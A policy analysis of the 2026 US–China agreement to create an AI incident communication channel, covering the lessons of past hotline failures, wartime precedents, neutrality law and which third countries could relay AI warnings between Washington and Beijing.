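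On 20 September Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. He left export controls on computer chips out of the proposal, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The talks were part of a round of trade negotiations led by Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. China Daily's *Consensus reached on key issues* (2026) described the talks as the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism.

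Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit a few days later. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese list of results, with AI seventh. The two sides agreed to establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", which would hold its next exchange in November, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

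The American text has the same two AI commitments in almost the same words, but it uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese list keeps "AI". The difference is harmless in a press release, but a channel for urgent notices will need a shared glossary.

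Bessent discussed the subject again in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release. But the incident channel was not yet working. People briefed on the preparations told Reuters that month that communication still depended largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA.

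The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced little in writing. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. They also agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations. Xinhua's account does not mention the incident channel. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, published soon afterwards, reported that the United States had not yet issued its own account. Bessent later said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement included this.

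Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. They had a new dispute over American restrictions on AI chips and a trade truce that ran only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Those dates matter for the channel because its sponsors, Bessent and He, are also the trade negotiators. Both have direct access to their presidents, which probably explains how the idea went from proposal to summit agreement in under a week. But if the channel is part of the trade talks, it could easily stall when they do. IAPS wanted it to have its own hosts and a formal status that would outlast any one set of officials.

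### Who picks up, and for what

The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether the agreed text defined an incident, and "who sits at each end". Neither government has published an answer.

Experts who spoke to VOA after the September summit already had different thresholds in mind for a notice. The consultant Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. The Medicare breach would have met Triolo's threshold if the victim had been Chinese, but probably not Chan's. The IAPS definition would also exclude it, because nobody needed an urgent large-scale response.

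A low threshold would be a problem in wartime, when both countries would be breaking into each other's networks on purpose. A government that had promised to report every intrusion by an AI agent would have to either expose its own operations or stay silent about some of them. The other side could not then tell what silence meant. The higher threshold would suit a war better, although a government might learn only after some hours that an intrusion had become serious.

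It is also unclear who would answer the line. Triolo thought the job would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. One duty officer cannot settle a technical question and alert a president at the same time, so the channel would need a rule for passing the most serious notices upward.

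Neither government can report what its companies have not told it. As the Hugging Face break-in showed, an American laboratory could cause a serious incident without any clear duty to tell Washington. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, and within one hour for critical infrastructure. Those rules mainly cover harm to an operator's own network, so they would help Beijing learn of an American agent in a Chinese port more than of a Chinese company's agent in an American port. Elmgren and Koh accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start building the channel anyway because waiting for mature rules could take too long.

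### Calls that nobody answered

The history of existing US–China lines is the main argument against relying on a new one. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government said it had targeted the building by mistake. This was about as close as the two countries have come to needing an incident notice, and their leaders had a new hotline for sending one. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the hotline went unanswered. President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Clinton for a week.

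Calls on the hotline went unanswered again in April 2001, when an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island, where China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

The defence line has worked no better. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled related military talks. It never formally suspended the line, but Elmgren and Koh judge that the cancellations left it effectively unusable. The line also went unused during the dispute over the Chinese balloon in February 2023. Even when relations are good, a call requires 48 hours' notice, so if an AI agent cut a port's power on a Saturday morning, the defence ministers could not use the line to discuss it until Monday.

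Disputes over Taiwan also caused several of the other interruptions. China suspended military exchanges in 2010 after an American arms sale to the island, and suspended arms control talks in July 2024 for the same reason. The arms control talks were civilian and belonged to the foreign ministry department that now also handles AI. The contacts cancelled in 2022 had included talks on climate change and cooperation against drug trafficking. Moving the AI channel out of military hands may therefore protect it less than IAPS hopes, though Elmgren and Koh concede that no channel is immune to political shocks.

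Advocates of a direct line can reasonably reply that in 1999 the caller had little to offer except an apology, and Beijing could show its anger by refusing to hear it. A notice about a runaway AI system would contain information the receiver needed, such as which passwords to cancel, and an official who ignored it would prolong the damage to his own country. That makes an answer more likely, but only if the person deciding whether to pick up knows what the call is about. A short text message would avoid part of this problem because it arrives whether or not anyone wants to talk.

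Regular use might help too, and both IAPS proposals depend on it. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) takes the same position in its title. Today the line is normally silent. If clerks exchanged a test message every morning, a refusal to answer would be a visible decision that somebody had to make.

### Enemies who kept talking

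Some adversaries have kept direct lines working in wartime. On 1 March 2022, five days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the American and Russian militaries opened a telephone line to prevent accidental clashes. It connected the headquarters of US forces in Europe, in Stuttgart, Germany, with the defence ministry in Moscow. That November, American officials said they had used it only once apart from regular tests, to raise concerns about Russian operations near critical infrastructure in Ukraine.

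The nuclear risk centres also kept working. In November 2024 Russia used them to alert Washington about half an hour before it fired a new type of ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. An American officer watching an unknown type of missile rise from Russia had good reason to want that message. The closest equivalent for AI would be a standard notice that a duty office sends without waiting for a political decision.

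As in the Cold War cases, though, the two countries were not fighting each other. India and Pakistan used a direct line while fighting in May 2025, when they exchanged missile and drone strikes for four days. Their armies have a hotline between the officers in charge of military operations. On 10 May the Pakistani officer called his Indian counterpart, and they agreed that both sides would stop firing about an hour and a half later.

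The United States and China communicated directly during the Korean War. In the summer of 1951 the American commander proposed truce talks in a radio broadcast, and the Chinese and North Korean commanders replied by radio. The talks began at Kaesong, a town both sides had agreed not to attack. The Communist side broke off the talks in August, accusing the Americans of breaking that agreement, which the Americans denied. On 10 September an American aircraft did fire on Kaesong after a navigation error. This time the American-led command investigated, admitted the mistake and expressed regret. Within two weeks the Chinese and North Korean commanders offered to resume the talks.

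That is the nearest precedent for a direct incident notice between these two countries at war. It succeeded with little more than officers who could meet at a known place and an admission that caused the sender some embarrassment. But the two armies had been fighting for months before they had any such arrangement, and the mistake did little damage. Nobody knows whether Beijing would have accepted the same explanation if the aircraft had destroyed a power station.

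### Asking a third party to reopen the line

Advocates of intermediaries can grant most of this and still point out that the US–China lines failed in crises, when they were needed. Pakistan carried messages between Washington and Tehran in 2026 because the two governments were not ready to deal with each other directly. The advocates' best reply may be to propose a smaller role for the intermediary, which would get the two sides talking directly and then withdraw.

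Third countries have helped Washington and Beijing open a direct line before. In July 1955, after months of fighting over islands held by Taiwan's government, the United States, which had no embassy in Beijing, used the British mission there to propose talks between ambassadors. The talks began in Geneva within weeks, later moved to Warsaw and continued on and off until 1970. In June 1962, when Beijing feared an invasion from Taiwan, the American ambassador used the Warsaw channel to tell his Chinese counterpart that Washington would not support one.

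Pakistan's president, Yahya Khan, carried messages between Washington and Beijing for President Nixon in 1970 and 1971, and Henry Kissinger flew secretly from Pakistan to Beijing in July 1971. Afterwards the two governments communicated directly, mostly through the Chinese embassy in Paris. The relay had been slow, and one reply that Yahya Khan collected in Beijing in November 1970 did not reach the White House until December.

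The same combination appeared in South Asia in 2025. American officials called leaders in India and Pakistan in the hours before the two armies used their hotline. Washington took credit for the ceasefire, while India insisted that the two militaries had arranged it themselves. Both accounts could be partly true, since outside pressure may have persuaded the armies to use the hotline they already had.

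Helping to reopen a line is a much simpler task for a third country than carrying a warning. The Swiss ambassador in Beijing would not need to understand the AI system, and Washington would not have to tell the Swiss anything about it. The ambassador could just say that the Americans have an urgent notice about an AI failure and want the Chinese duty office to accept it. A Chinese leader who had publicly cut off contact with Washington could agree to a Swiss request without appearing to back down.

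A government that had decided to ignore the line could ignore the Swiss too, and no ambassador could arrange any of this within minutes. The method would suit failures that unfold over hours, or a war in which the line had been silent for weeks and neither government wanted to call first. If the equipment had failed, the third country might also help to replace it. The Institute for Security and Technology, where Kelly and her colleagues work, has a project called CATALINK that aims to build a communications system sturdy enough to help prevent or limit a conflict.

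Washington and Beijing could write a fallback into the channel's rules before they need it. If a daily test message went unanswered for 24 hours, the ambassadors of one agreed country would ask in both capitals whether the line was broken or one side had decided to stop answering. Each government would then at least know which had happened.

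## Which third countries could keep access to both sides

Even that simple fallback needs a country whose ambassadors can still get appointments in both Washington and Beijing several weeks into a war. Many people doubt that any country with something useful to say about AI would qualify. Singapore has long had good relations with both capitals. But in *What the great powers demand of Singapore*, Ng Chee Khern, who used to run the country's air force and later its foreign intelligence service, expects the pressure to choose sides to arrive as specific demands, perhaps all at once if there is a war.

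### Bases, chips and trade

American forces would find it very hard to fight over Taiwan without other countries' bases. They would want airfields in Japan and the Philippines, ports in Australia and probably repair yards in Singapore. If a government let American aircraft take off from its runways, it would be helping to fight China, and Beijing would treat it as a participant in the war. Refusing would anger Washington when it badly needed the help.

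Countries that do serious work on AI also depend on chips designed by American companies, and most of the models that are hardest to understand from outside are American. Washington can withhold both, and it has asked companies to keep new models from the British institute. Beijing mainly applies pressure through trade. China is the largest trading partner of most of its neighbours, and it held up imports of Australian barley, wine and coal in 2020 after Canberra called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19.

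The Network of AI safety institutes illustrates the sceptics' concern. Of its nine founding members besides the United States, six (Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea) have defence treaties with Washington. Another is the European Union, and most of its member states belong to NATO. The United States named Kenya a "major non-NATO ally" in 2024, and Singapore hosts American warships.

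Governments at war have often accepted messages from countries with ties to their enemy. The sceptics assume otherwise when they conclude that no country could both explain an AI failure and keep Beijing's trust, because any country with the expertise would be on the American side.

### What a neutral state owes

Treaties signed at The Hague in October 1907 still supply the basic rules of neutrality. One of them, the *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907), covers war on land. Belligerents may not move troops or supplies across neutral territory or set up military radio stations there, and the neutral state must stop them if they try. It may let its companies sell weapons to the belligerents and let both sides use its telegraph and telephone cables, but any restrictions it imposes on these activities must apply equally to both sides.

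The *Convention Concerning the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers in Naval War* (1907) matters more for a war over an island. Belligerents may not use neutral ports as a base for naval operations. Unless local law sets different limits, their warships must leave within 24 hours, and no more than three from one side may be in a port at once. The ships may make only the repairs they need to be seaworthy and may not take on weapons. The neutral government itself may not supply either side with war material.

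None of this forbids carrying messages. A third treaty from the same conference, the *1907 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*, gives states outside a dispute the right to offer good offices "even during the course of hostilities" and bars either side from regarding the offer as unfriendly. Its preamble names both the American president and the emperor of China. Accepting mediation doesn't oblige a government to pause military operations, so it could take an AI warning from a neutral state while continuing to fight.

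The content of a message could still put a country's neutrality in question. If a neutral country's engineers, while explaining an American failure to Beijing, also showed how to break into the American system, they would be helping one side to fight. The 1907 texts do not mention software, so lawyers would have to argue this from the rules on war material. Delivering a few lines at the sender's request about what an AI system had done should not raise this problem.

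The two conventions on neutrality formally apply only if every belligerent has joined them. Britain signed both but never ratified them, so they would formally stop applying if Britain entered the war. Most lawyers think the main rules bind all states as customary law anyway. They disagree more about whether neutral states must be impartial. Since the UN Charter outlawed aggressive war, the United States and others have argued that a state may help the victim of an attack and still stay out of the fighting, a position called qualified neutrality. Many European countries took this approach to the war in Ukraine. In a war over Taiwan, governments would not agree on who the victim was, because Beijing denies that Taiwan is a state.

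In practice, then, a country could keep every rule of 1907 and still find that one side would not deal with it.

### Switzerland: the Russian refusal

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Switzerland sent no troops or weapons to Ukraine and refused to let Germany pass on Swiss-made ammunition. But within days of the invasion it began copying the European Union's sanctions, and it has since adopted most of them. In August 2022, Bern and Kyiv outlined a mandate for Switzerland to represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow. According to DW's *Moscow* (2022), the Swiss also offered to represent Russia's interests in Ukraine.

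According to Swissinfo's *Russia says Switzerland cannot represent its interests in Ukraine*, Russian foreign ministry spokesman Ivan Nechayev answered that Switzerland could neither carry messages nor represent anyone, because it had given up its neutrality by joining the Western sanctions. Moscow's legal argument was weak, since the 1907 conventions do not mention financial sanctions. Russia could still reject Switzerland, because a protecting power needs the consent of both sides.

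Moscow was not consistent about this. It kept its Swiss representation in Georgia, according to RFE/RL's report on the refusal, and it had just accepted help from Turkey, which was much closer to Russia's enemies than Switzerland was. Turkey belongs to NATO, and a Turkish company had sold Ukraine armed drones, but Turkey had not joined the sanctions. Turkey and the UN arranged the agreements on exporting Ukrainian grain that Russia and Ukraine signed in Istanbul on 22 July 2022, less than three weeks before Nechayev spoke.

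Russia tolerated an ally of its enemies that kept trading with Russia and could offer something it wanted. If Beijing behaved the same way, joining sanctions against China would disqualify a country sooner than a treaty with the United States would. This is only one case, and China might be stricter about a war on its own coast.

### Switzerland: pressure from Washington

Washington can limit what Switzerland does for an enemy of the United States. American sanctions on Iran have allowed sales of food and medicine since around 2000, but after the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, few banks would handle the payments for fear of American penalties.

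The Swiss government did not open a special channel, the Swiss Humanitarian Trade Arrangement, until February 2020. The US Treasury assured a participating bank that it would not be punished. In return, the bank and the exporters had to supply detailed information on their Iranian partners, which the Swiss authorities shared with the Treasury. Switzerland had not joined the American sanctions, but its drug companies in effect needed American permission to sell medicines to Iranians, and few transactions went through.

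Diplomatic notes don't pass through banks, and Washington wanted the Swiss to keep talking to Tehran. If it ever wanted them to stop talking to Beijing, it could also use tariffs and arms sales to press them. In August 2025 President Trump put a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, which he agreed in November to cut to 15%, and the Swiss air force is waiting for American F-35 fighters.

### Switzerland: the vote on neutrality

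In September 2026 Swiss voters considered a proposal to write "perpetual and armed" neutrality into the constitution. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* (2026), Switzerland could not have cooperated with a military alliance unless it faced an attack, and it could not have imposed sanctions on a country at war, apart from those of the United Nations. Because China has a veto in the UN Security Council, the second rule would in effect have prevented Switzerland from sanctioning China during a war.

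Swiss voters rejected an initiative to enshrine stricter neutrality rules, with 70.15% voting no and a majority against it in all 26 cantons. Supporters had said the rules would protect Switzerland's credibility as a mediator, according to News' *Swiss voters overwhelmingly reject initiative to enshrine stricter neutrality rules* (2026). Moscow had urged a yes vote, The Straits Times' *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality by big margin* reported.

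Switzerland's foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, insisted that the country "will remain neutral in the future". He also said the government could keep deciding on economic sanctions case by case, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026). That freedom is useful to Bern, but it means Beijing cannot know beforehand what Switzerland would do in a war over Taiwan.

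Switzerland's past behaviour gives Beijing some reassurance. It has had a free-trade agreement with China since 2014, and it did not copy the sanctions that the European Union placed on Chinese officials in 2021 over the treatment of Uyghurs. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported Cassis's assurances and the approving comments of Swiss newspapers without complaint. If the European Union punished China for attacking Taiwan, however, the Swiss government would again have to decide whether to adopt EU sanctions, as it did over Russia in February 2022, and it would have much more trade to lose on both sides. Switzerland would be better placed as a messenger if it told Washington and Beijing in advance that it would exempt embassies, official payments and communications equipment from any sanctions.

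### Singapore and the American bases

Singapore's ministers are often asked about choosing sides, and their answers have varied. In June 2025 the defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, said, "If we have to choose sides, may we choose the side of principles", according to Malay Mail's *Singapore will choose principles over power in global conflicts* (2025). In September 2026 he said that Singapore always chooses "Singapore's side", as The Business Times' *Singapore ‘always chooses Singapore’s side’ amid US-China rivalry* reported. Chan also said he had recently tried in private to bring opposing parties together, but he did not name them.

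It isn't obvious what Chan's principles would require in a war over Taiwan. He warned in 2025 that the world would be very dangerous if one country could march into another to right the wrongs of history. He was talking about Ukraine, over which Singapore had imposed its own sanctions on Russia in March 2022. Moscow then put Singapore on a list of unfriendly countries. But Singapore has a one-China policy and does not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it could condemn the use of force without treating the case as another Ukraine or imposing sanctions.

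The American military presence is harder to explain away. A 1990 agreement gives US forces access to Singapore's air and naval bases, and a 1998 addendum extended it to Changi Naval Base, according to the *Fact Sheet* from Singapore's defence ministry (MINDEF). The two governments renewed the agreement in 2019 for another 15 years. American fighters, P-8 Poseidon submarine-hunting patrol aircraft and small warships called Littoral Combat Ships have all operated from the island in rotation, according to MINDEF's *Singapore and US to Renew Defence Memorandum of Understanding*. The US Department of War's *Readout of Secretary of War Pete Hegseth's Meetings* records that on 29 May 2026 the two sides advanced commitments to expand these deployments.

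A neutral Singapore could not let US patrol aircraft and warships keep using its bases as they do now during a war with China. Aircraft searching for Chinese submarines from a Singaporean runway would be using neutral territory to fight. Warships would have to leave Changi after a day or so, unless Singapore allowed longer stays and gave the Chinese navy the same right. Singapore also has a defence agreement with China, which the two countries expanded in 2019, so equal access is a little more plausible than it sounds.

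If Singapore closed Changi to American forces, Washington would lose a port when it wanted one and might well decide that Singapore was no friend. Beijing would reach the same conclusion if Singapore kept the bases open. If it wanted to act as an intermediary, Singapore's least bad choice might be to ask the Americans to move their combat aircraft and ships elsewhere, but let them keep a small office for repairs and supplies unrelated to the fighting. Both sides might tolerate this, though neither would be happy with it.

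China has already shown Singapore how it might apply pressure. In November 2016, customs officers in Hong Kong seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from an exercise in Taiwan, where Singapore's army has trained since the 1970s. Beijing then demanded that Singapore respect the one-China principle. Hong Kong returned the vehicles about two months later.

A blockade would put further demands on Singapore, because much of China's oil passes through the neighbouring Strait of Malacca. In April 2026, after Iran had disrupted shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called that crisis only a rehearsal for a war between the United States and China. Antena 3's *Avertisment din Singapore* reports that he had told both powers that Singapore would take no part in any attempt to close or blockade the waters around it. If the US Navy tried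 to stop Chinese tankers there, Singapore, a friend of both countries, would have to openly oppose the United States or let China down.

After meeting both Trump and Xi in November 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore would do well as long as the United States and China did not collide, and that he did not expect a collision, according to The Business Times' *Singapore can ‘make a good living’ in a multipolar world*.

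### The chip-licence rule of November 2026

That same month the United States used Singapore's need for chips against it in peacetime. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced that, from 19 November, companies would need an American licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and wanted to keep China from obtaining or using the chips. Exports to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) now need licences as well, except in deals that involve only certain pre-approved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

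The rule also requires an American licence for any data centre in the world that uses these chips to provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Washington said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or blacklisting. It can add more countries to the list, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

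The immediate cause was a scandal over Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's reported global revenue in 2025, but most of the chips never entered the country and only 1% were used there, as Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports.

Companies with American parents are exempt from the licence requirement if they meet reporting rules, so Amazon can put chips in a Singapore data centre more easily than Singtel, the national telephone company. Singtel runs RE:AI, a computing service used mostly by public bodies and research agencies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge* reported that Singtel had yet to install a third of RE:AI's planned capacity. Singtel expected little disruption but said it would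 work with the government to get the licences it needed.

Singaporean researchers would test an AI model on the sorts of machines that need US export licences or are rented from Amazon. In a war, Washington could refuse the licences or tell Amazon to cut off an account. Even if a country stayed in active diplomatic contact with Beijing, its technical staff could run short of computing power within months.

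Singapore's response may cause it more trouble with Beijing than the rule itself. Wong said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. That position would help a neutral state, because it could say the one-sided restrictions were America's. But he also offered to help American officials carry out checks in Singapore, and said the two governments were discussing how to share information so that Washington could enforce its own controls. In wartime, helping one belligerent find its enemy's customers would look far from impartial.

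In *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*, Chen reads the rule as a sign that Washington will increasingly act alone over chips, even at its partners' expense. There is some evidence against this. The Commerce Department described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) inferred from this that the administration was divided over whether to issue it. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi still welcomed Trump warmly that week. Officials on both sides were willing to keep talking during the chip dispute, though the two countries were not at war.

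### What Washington and Beijing ask of allies

Washington has also asked some allies to commit before any war begins. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, had been pressing Japanese and Australian officials to say what their countries would do if the United States and China fought over Taiwan. The request was awkward because the United States has long declined to say whether it would defend the island. Australia's defence industry minister, Pat Conroy, replied that the government of the day would decide whether to send troops and would not commit in advance. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was starting a visit to China that weekend. Japan's defence ministry called the question hypothetical.

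Four months later, in November 2025, Japan's new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, gave a clearer answer. She told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan involving warships could threaten Japan's survival, the legal condition under which Japanese forces may fight alongside an ally. In response, China told its citizens not to travel to Japan and stopped buying Japanese seafood. In January 2026 it banned the export to Japan of goods with military uses. Relations had not recovered by late March, when Wong visited both countries and, according to CNA's *ASEAN countries won't take sides in US-China rivalry*, described their relationship as going through a difficult phase.

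Neither country is a likely messenger. But the episode suggests that a government hoping to carry messages should say as little as possible about the war beforehand, and Washington is making that harder for its allies.

### Britain

Britain hasn't said what it would do over Taiwan either. Its defence secretary, John Healey, came quite close to saying in July 2025, when he visited northern Australia, where a British aircraft carrier had just arrived. Asked about a conflict with China, he said that if it came to fighting, "Australia and the UK are nations that will fight together", and added that Britain wanted a peaceful settlement.

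Britain could stay out of a limited US–China war without breaking a treaty, but probably not out of a general one. Under AUKUS, a pact made in 2021, Britain and the United States are helping Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines, and from 2027 British and American submarines are due to take turns operating from a base near Perth. AUKUS does not oblige its members to go to war. NATO's promise of mutual defence doesn't cover American territory in the Pacific, so a Chinese missile attack on Guam would not trigger it, though an attack on California would.

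Britain's intelligence ties to the United States would make its neutrality hard to believe in any case. The two countries have shared intercepted communications under a formal agreement since 1946, in an arrangement that now includes Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This exchange would almost certainly continue in a war, and China would assume that British agencies were helping to find its ships. Britain would probably also impose sanctions, as it did on Russia. When it joined Western sanctions over Xinjiang in 2021, China responded by banning several British members of parliament from the country.

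Historical precedent suggests Britain's chances of keeping access are slightly better. London recognised the Communist government in January 1950, and British diplomats stayed in Beijing throughout the Korean War while British soldiers were fighting Chinese ones. The diplomats had little influence, and Beijing did not accept them as a full diplomatic mission until 1954, but a year later the Americans used that mission to propose talks. Something similar might happen again in a limited war. The British could probably still deliver a note to a junior official, and Beijing would treat it as a message from Washington.

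### Pakistan, India, Malaysia and the UAE

Pakistan would have better access to Beijing than any of the countries above. China supplies about four-fifths of the weapons Pakistan imports and has paid for many of its roads and power stations. Pakistan's army chief also gets on well with Trump, as the Iran war showed, and the United States has a large influence over Pakistan's loans from the International Monetary Fund. But Washington might worry about what a country so dependent on China would do with technical information. Pakistan also has few specialists who could question either side about a frontier model.

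India has the people to act as an intermediary, but its relations with China are difficult. Indian and Chinese soldiers killed one another in a border fight in 2020, and India has a logistics agreement with the American armed forces. But it has no alliance with Washington and values its independence. Both sides dealt with India during the Korean War, when it carried a Chinese warning to Washington and later chaired the commission that looked after prisoners who refused to go home. India set up its own AI safety institute in 2025 and hosted a global AI summit in February 2026.

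Malaysia's strongest claim to keeping access to both sides is its role as a host of talks. In July 2025 it held the talks that produced a ceasefire between Thailand and Cambodia, and the American and Chinese ambassadors both attended. It has no treaty alliance with the United States or China. The November chip rule also affected its data centres, and its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply, according to Head Topics.

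The Gulf states have tried to buy from both sides. The UAE has gone furthest on AI, with its own models, a university devoted to the subject and very large orders for American chips. It has also recently mediated exchanges of thousands of prisoners between Russia and Ukraine. But its AI industry depends on Washington. TechRound (2026) notes that G42, the country's leading AI company, had to give up Chinese hardware to get its partnership with Microsoft, and quotes the technology founder Ahmad Shadid, who said the region's neutrality was "built on access to US chip infrastructure". American forces also use an air base near Abu Dhabi. Qatar, which hosts a larger one, had to stop mediating in 2026 when Iranian missiles were hitting the country. China is much further away than Iran, but its long-range missiles could pose a similar threat.

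### Access against expertise

The table shows judgments rather than measurements. Each cell gives three ratings, for a blockade, a limited war and a general war, in that order. High access means a country's envoy could probably see a senior official within a day. Medium means a slower or more suspicious reception, and low means the message might not get through. High expertise means a country's experts have regularly tested leading models before release. Medium means they could competently test a public model, and low means they would mostly depend on others.

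| Country | Access to Washington | Access to Beijing | AI expertise | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | High / high / high | Medium / low / low | High / high / medium | Shared intelligence and likely sanctions; expertise fades if American firms stop sending models |
| Singapore | High / high / medium | High / medium / low | Medium / medium / low | American bases; needs licences for chips |
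| Switzerland | High / high / medium | High / medium / medium | Medium / medium / medium | Long practice as a messenger; might copy EU sanctions |
| UAE | High / high / medium | High / medium / low | Medium / medium / low | Good relations with both; American air base and chips |
| India | High / medium / medium | Medium / medium / medium | Medium / medium / medium | No alliance with either; border dispute with China |
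| Pakistan | High / medium / low | High / high / high | Low / low / low | Chinese weapons and loans; personal ties to Trump |
| Malaysia | Medium / medium / low | High / high / medium | Low / low / low | No alliance with either; few specialists |

The ratings for a general war are the least certain. Little has been written about which countries would still receive ambassadors from both sides after attacks on American and Chinese cities, and damage to cables and airports could affect access more than any country's foreign policy. In a blockade, almost every country would keep decent access to both sides, but intermediaries would be less necessary because Washington and Beijing could probably still talk directly.

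An intermediary would be most useful in a limited war, and there the sceptics are partly right. Britain has the most expertise but the worst access to Beijing, and the reverse is true of Pakistan and Malaysia. The definitions produce some of this pattern, because American companies let only countries they trust test their unreleased models, and the close ties that earn this trust also make Beijing suspicious. The only way to close the gap would be to persuade Washington to let a less friendly country see the models.

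A country can develop ordinary skill at testing models without losing access to either side. Engineers in Zurich can download a Chinese model or an older American one without asking either government, and learn much about how such systems fail. Switzerland and India therefore do better in the middle column than sceptics would predict. Their experts could not say how the newest American model behaves, but they could ask sensible questions about an incident and notice when an explanation made no sense.

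Washington and Beijing could also each choose their own intermediary instead of looking for one country they both trust. The 1907 convention on settling disputes suggests this arrangement, with the two chosen states dealing directly with each other. The 1953 Korean armistice used a similar one, in which Switzerland and Sweden monitored the armistice for the American-led side, and Poland and Czechoslovakia did so for the Chinese and North Koreans. For AI warnings, the United States might choose Switzerland and China might choose Pakistan. Each government would then hear from a country it had chosen, but warnings would pass through one more foreign ministry, and Pakistan would need to borrow some engineers.

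## Whether international bodies keep working when their members are at war

A government that objects to a country's sanctions or military bases can refuse to use that country as a messenger, as Russia refused Switzerland. Governments find it harder to refuse an international organisation that they belong to, help fund and may help run, so supporters of international bodies expect them to keep contact with both sides. Sceptics answer that governments at war stop cooperating, and that no secretariat can carry on without them. The wars in Ukraine and Iran have produced evidence for both views, some of it from the same organisation.

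### Inspectors at the Zaporizhzhia plant

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Russia and Ukraine are both members. At 6.41 a.m. on 24 February 2022, the agency's emergency manager learned from Ukraine's nuclear regulator that Russian troops had reached Chernobyl. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2023), the agency then began publishing what it knew on a secure system that governments can use at any hour.

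Russian forces took the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, on 4 March 2022. Six days later Rafael Grossi, the Argentine director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), discussed nuclear safety with the Russian and Ukrainian foreign ministers in Turkey. IAEA staff have been at the plant continuously since 1 September 2022, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA ceasefire enables Zaporizhzhia power line repairs*. By January 2023 the agency also had staff at Ukraine's four other nuclear sites.

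In the first year of Russia's occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, Ukraine's regulator could not inspect the plant and had great difficulty communicating with it. The International Atomic Energy Agency partly made up for this loss of contact. It published more than 140 updates over the same period, which officials in Moscow, Kyiv and the countries downwind could all read.

When fighting cuts the plant's electricity supply, the agency also negotiates with both governments, asking them to stop firing around the damage while technicians repair it. The plant's six reactors no longer produce power, but their fuel still needs cooling, and the pumps need electricity from outside. The plant had ten power lines before the war and now depends on one. In January 2026, the agency proposed a ceasefire zone about 10 kilometres from a switchyard so that Ukrainian technicians could mend a backup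 line, according to the IAEA's *Update 336*.

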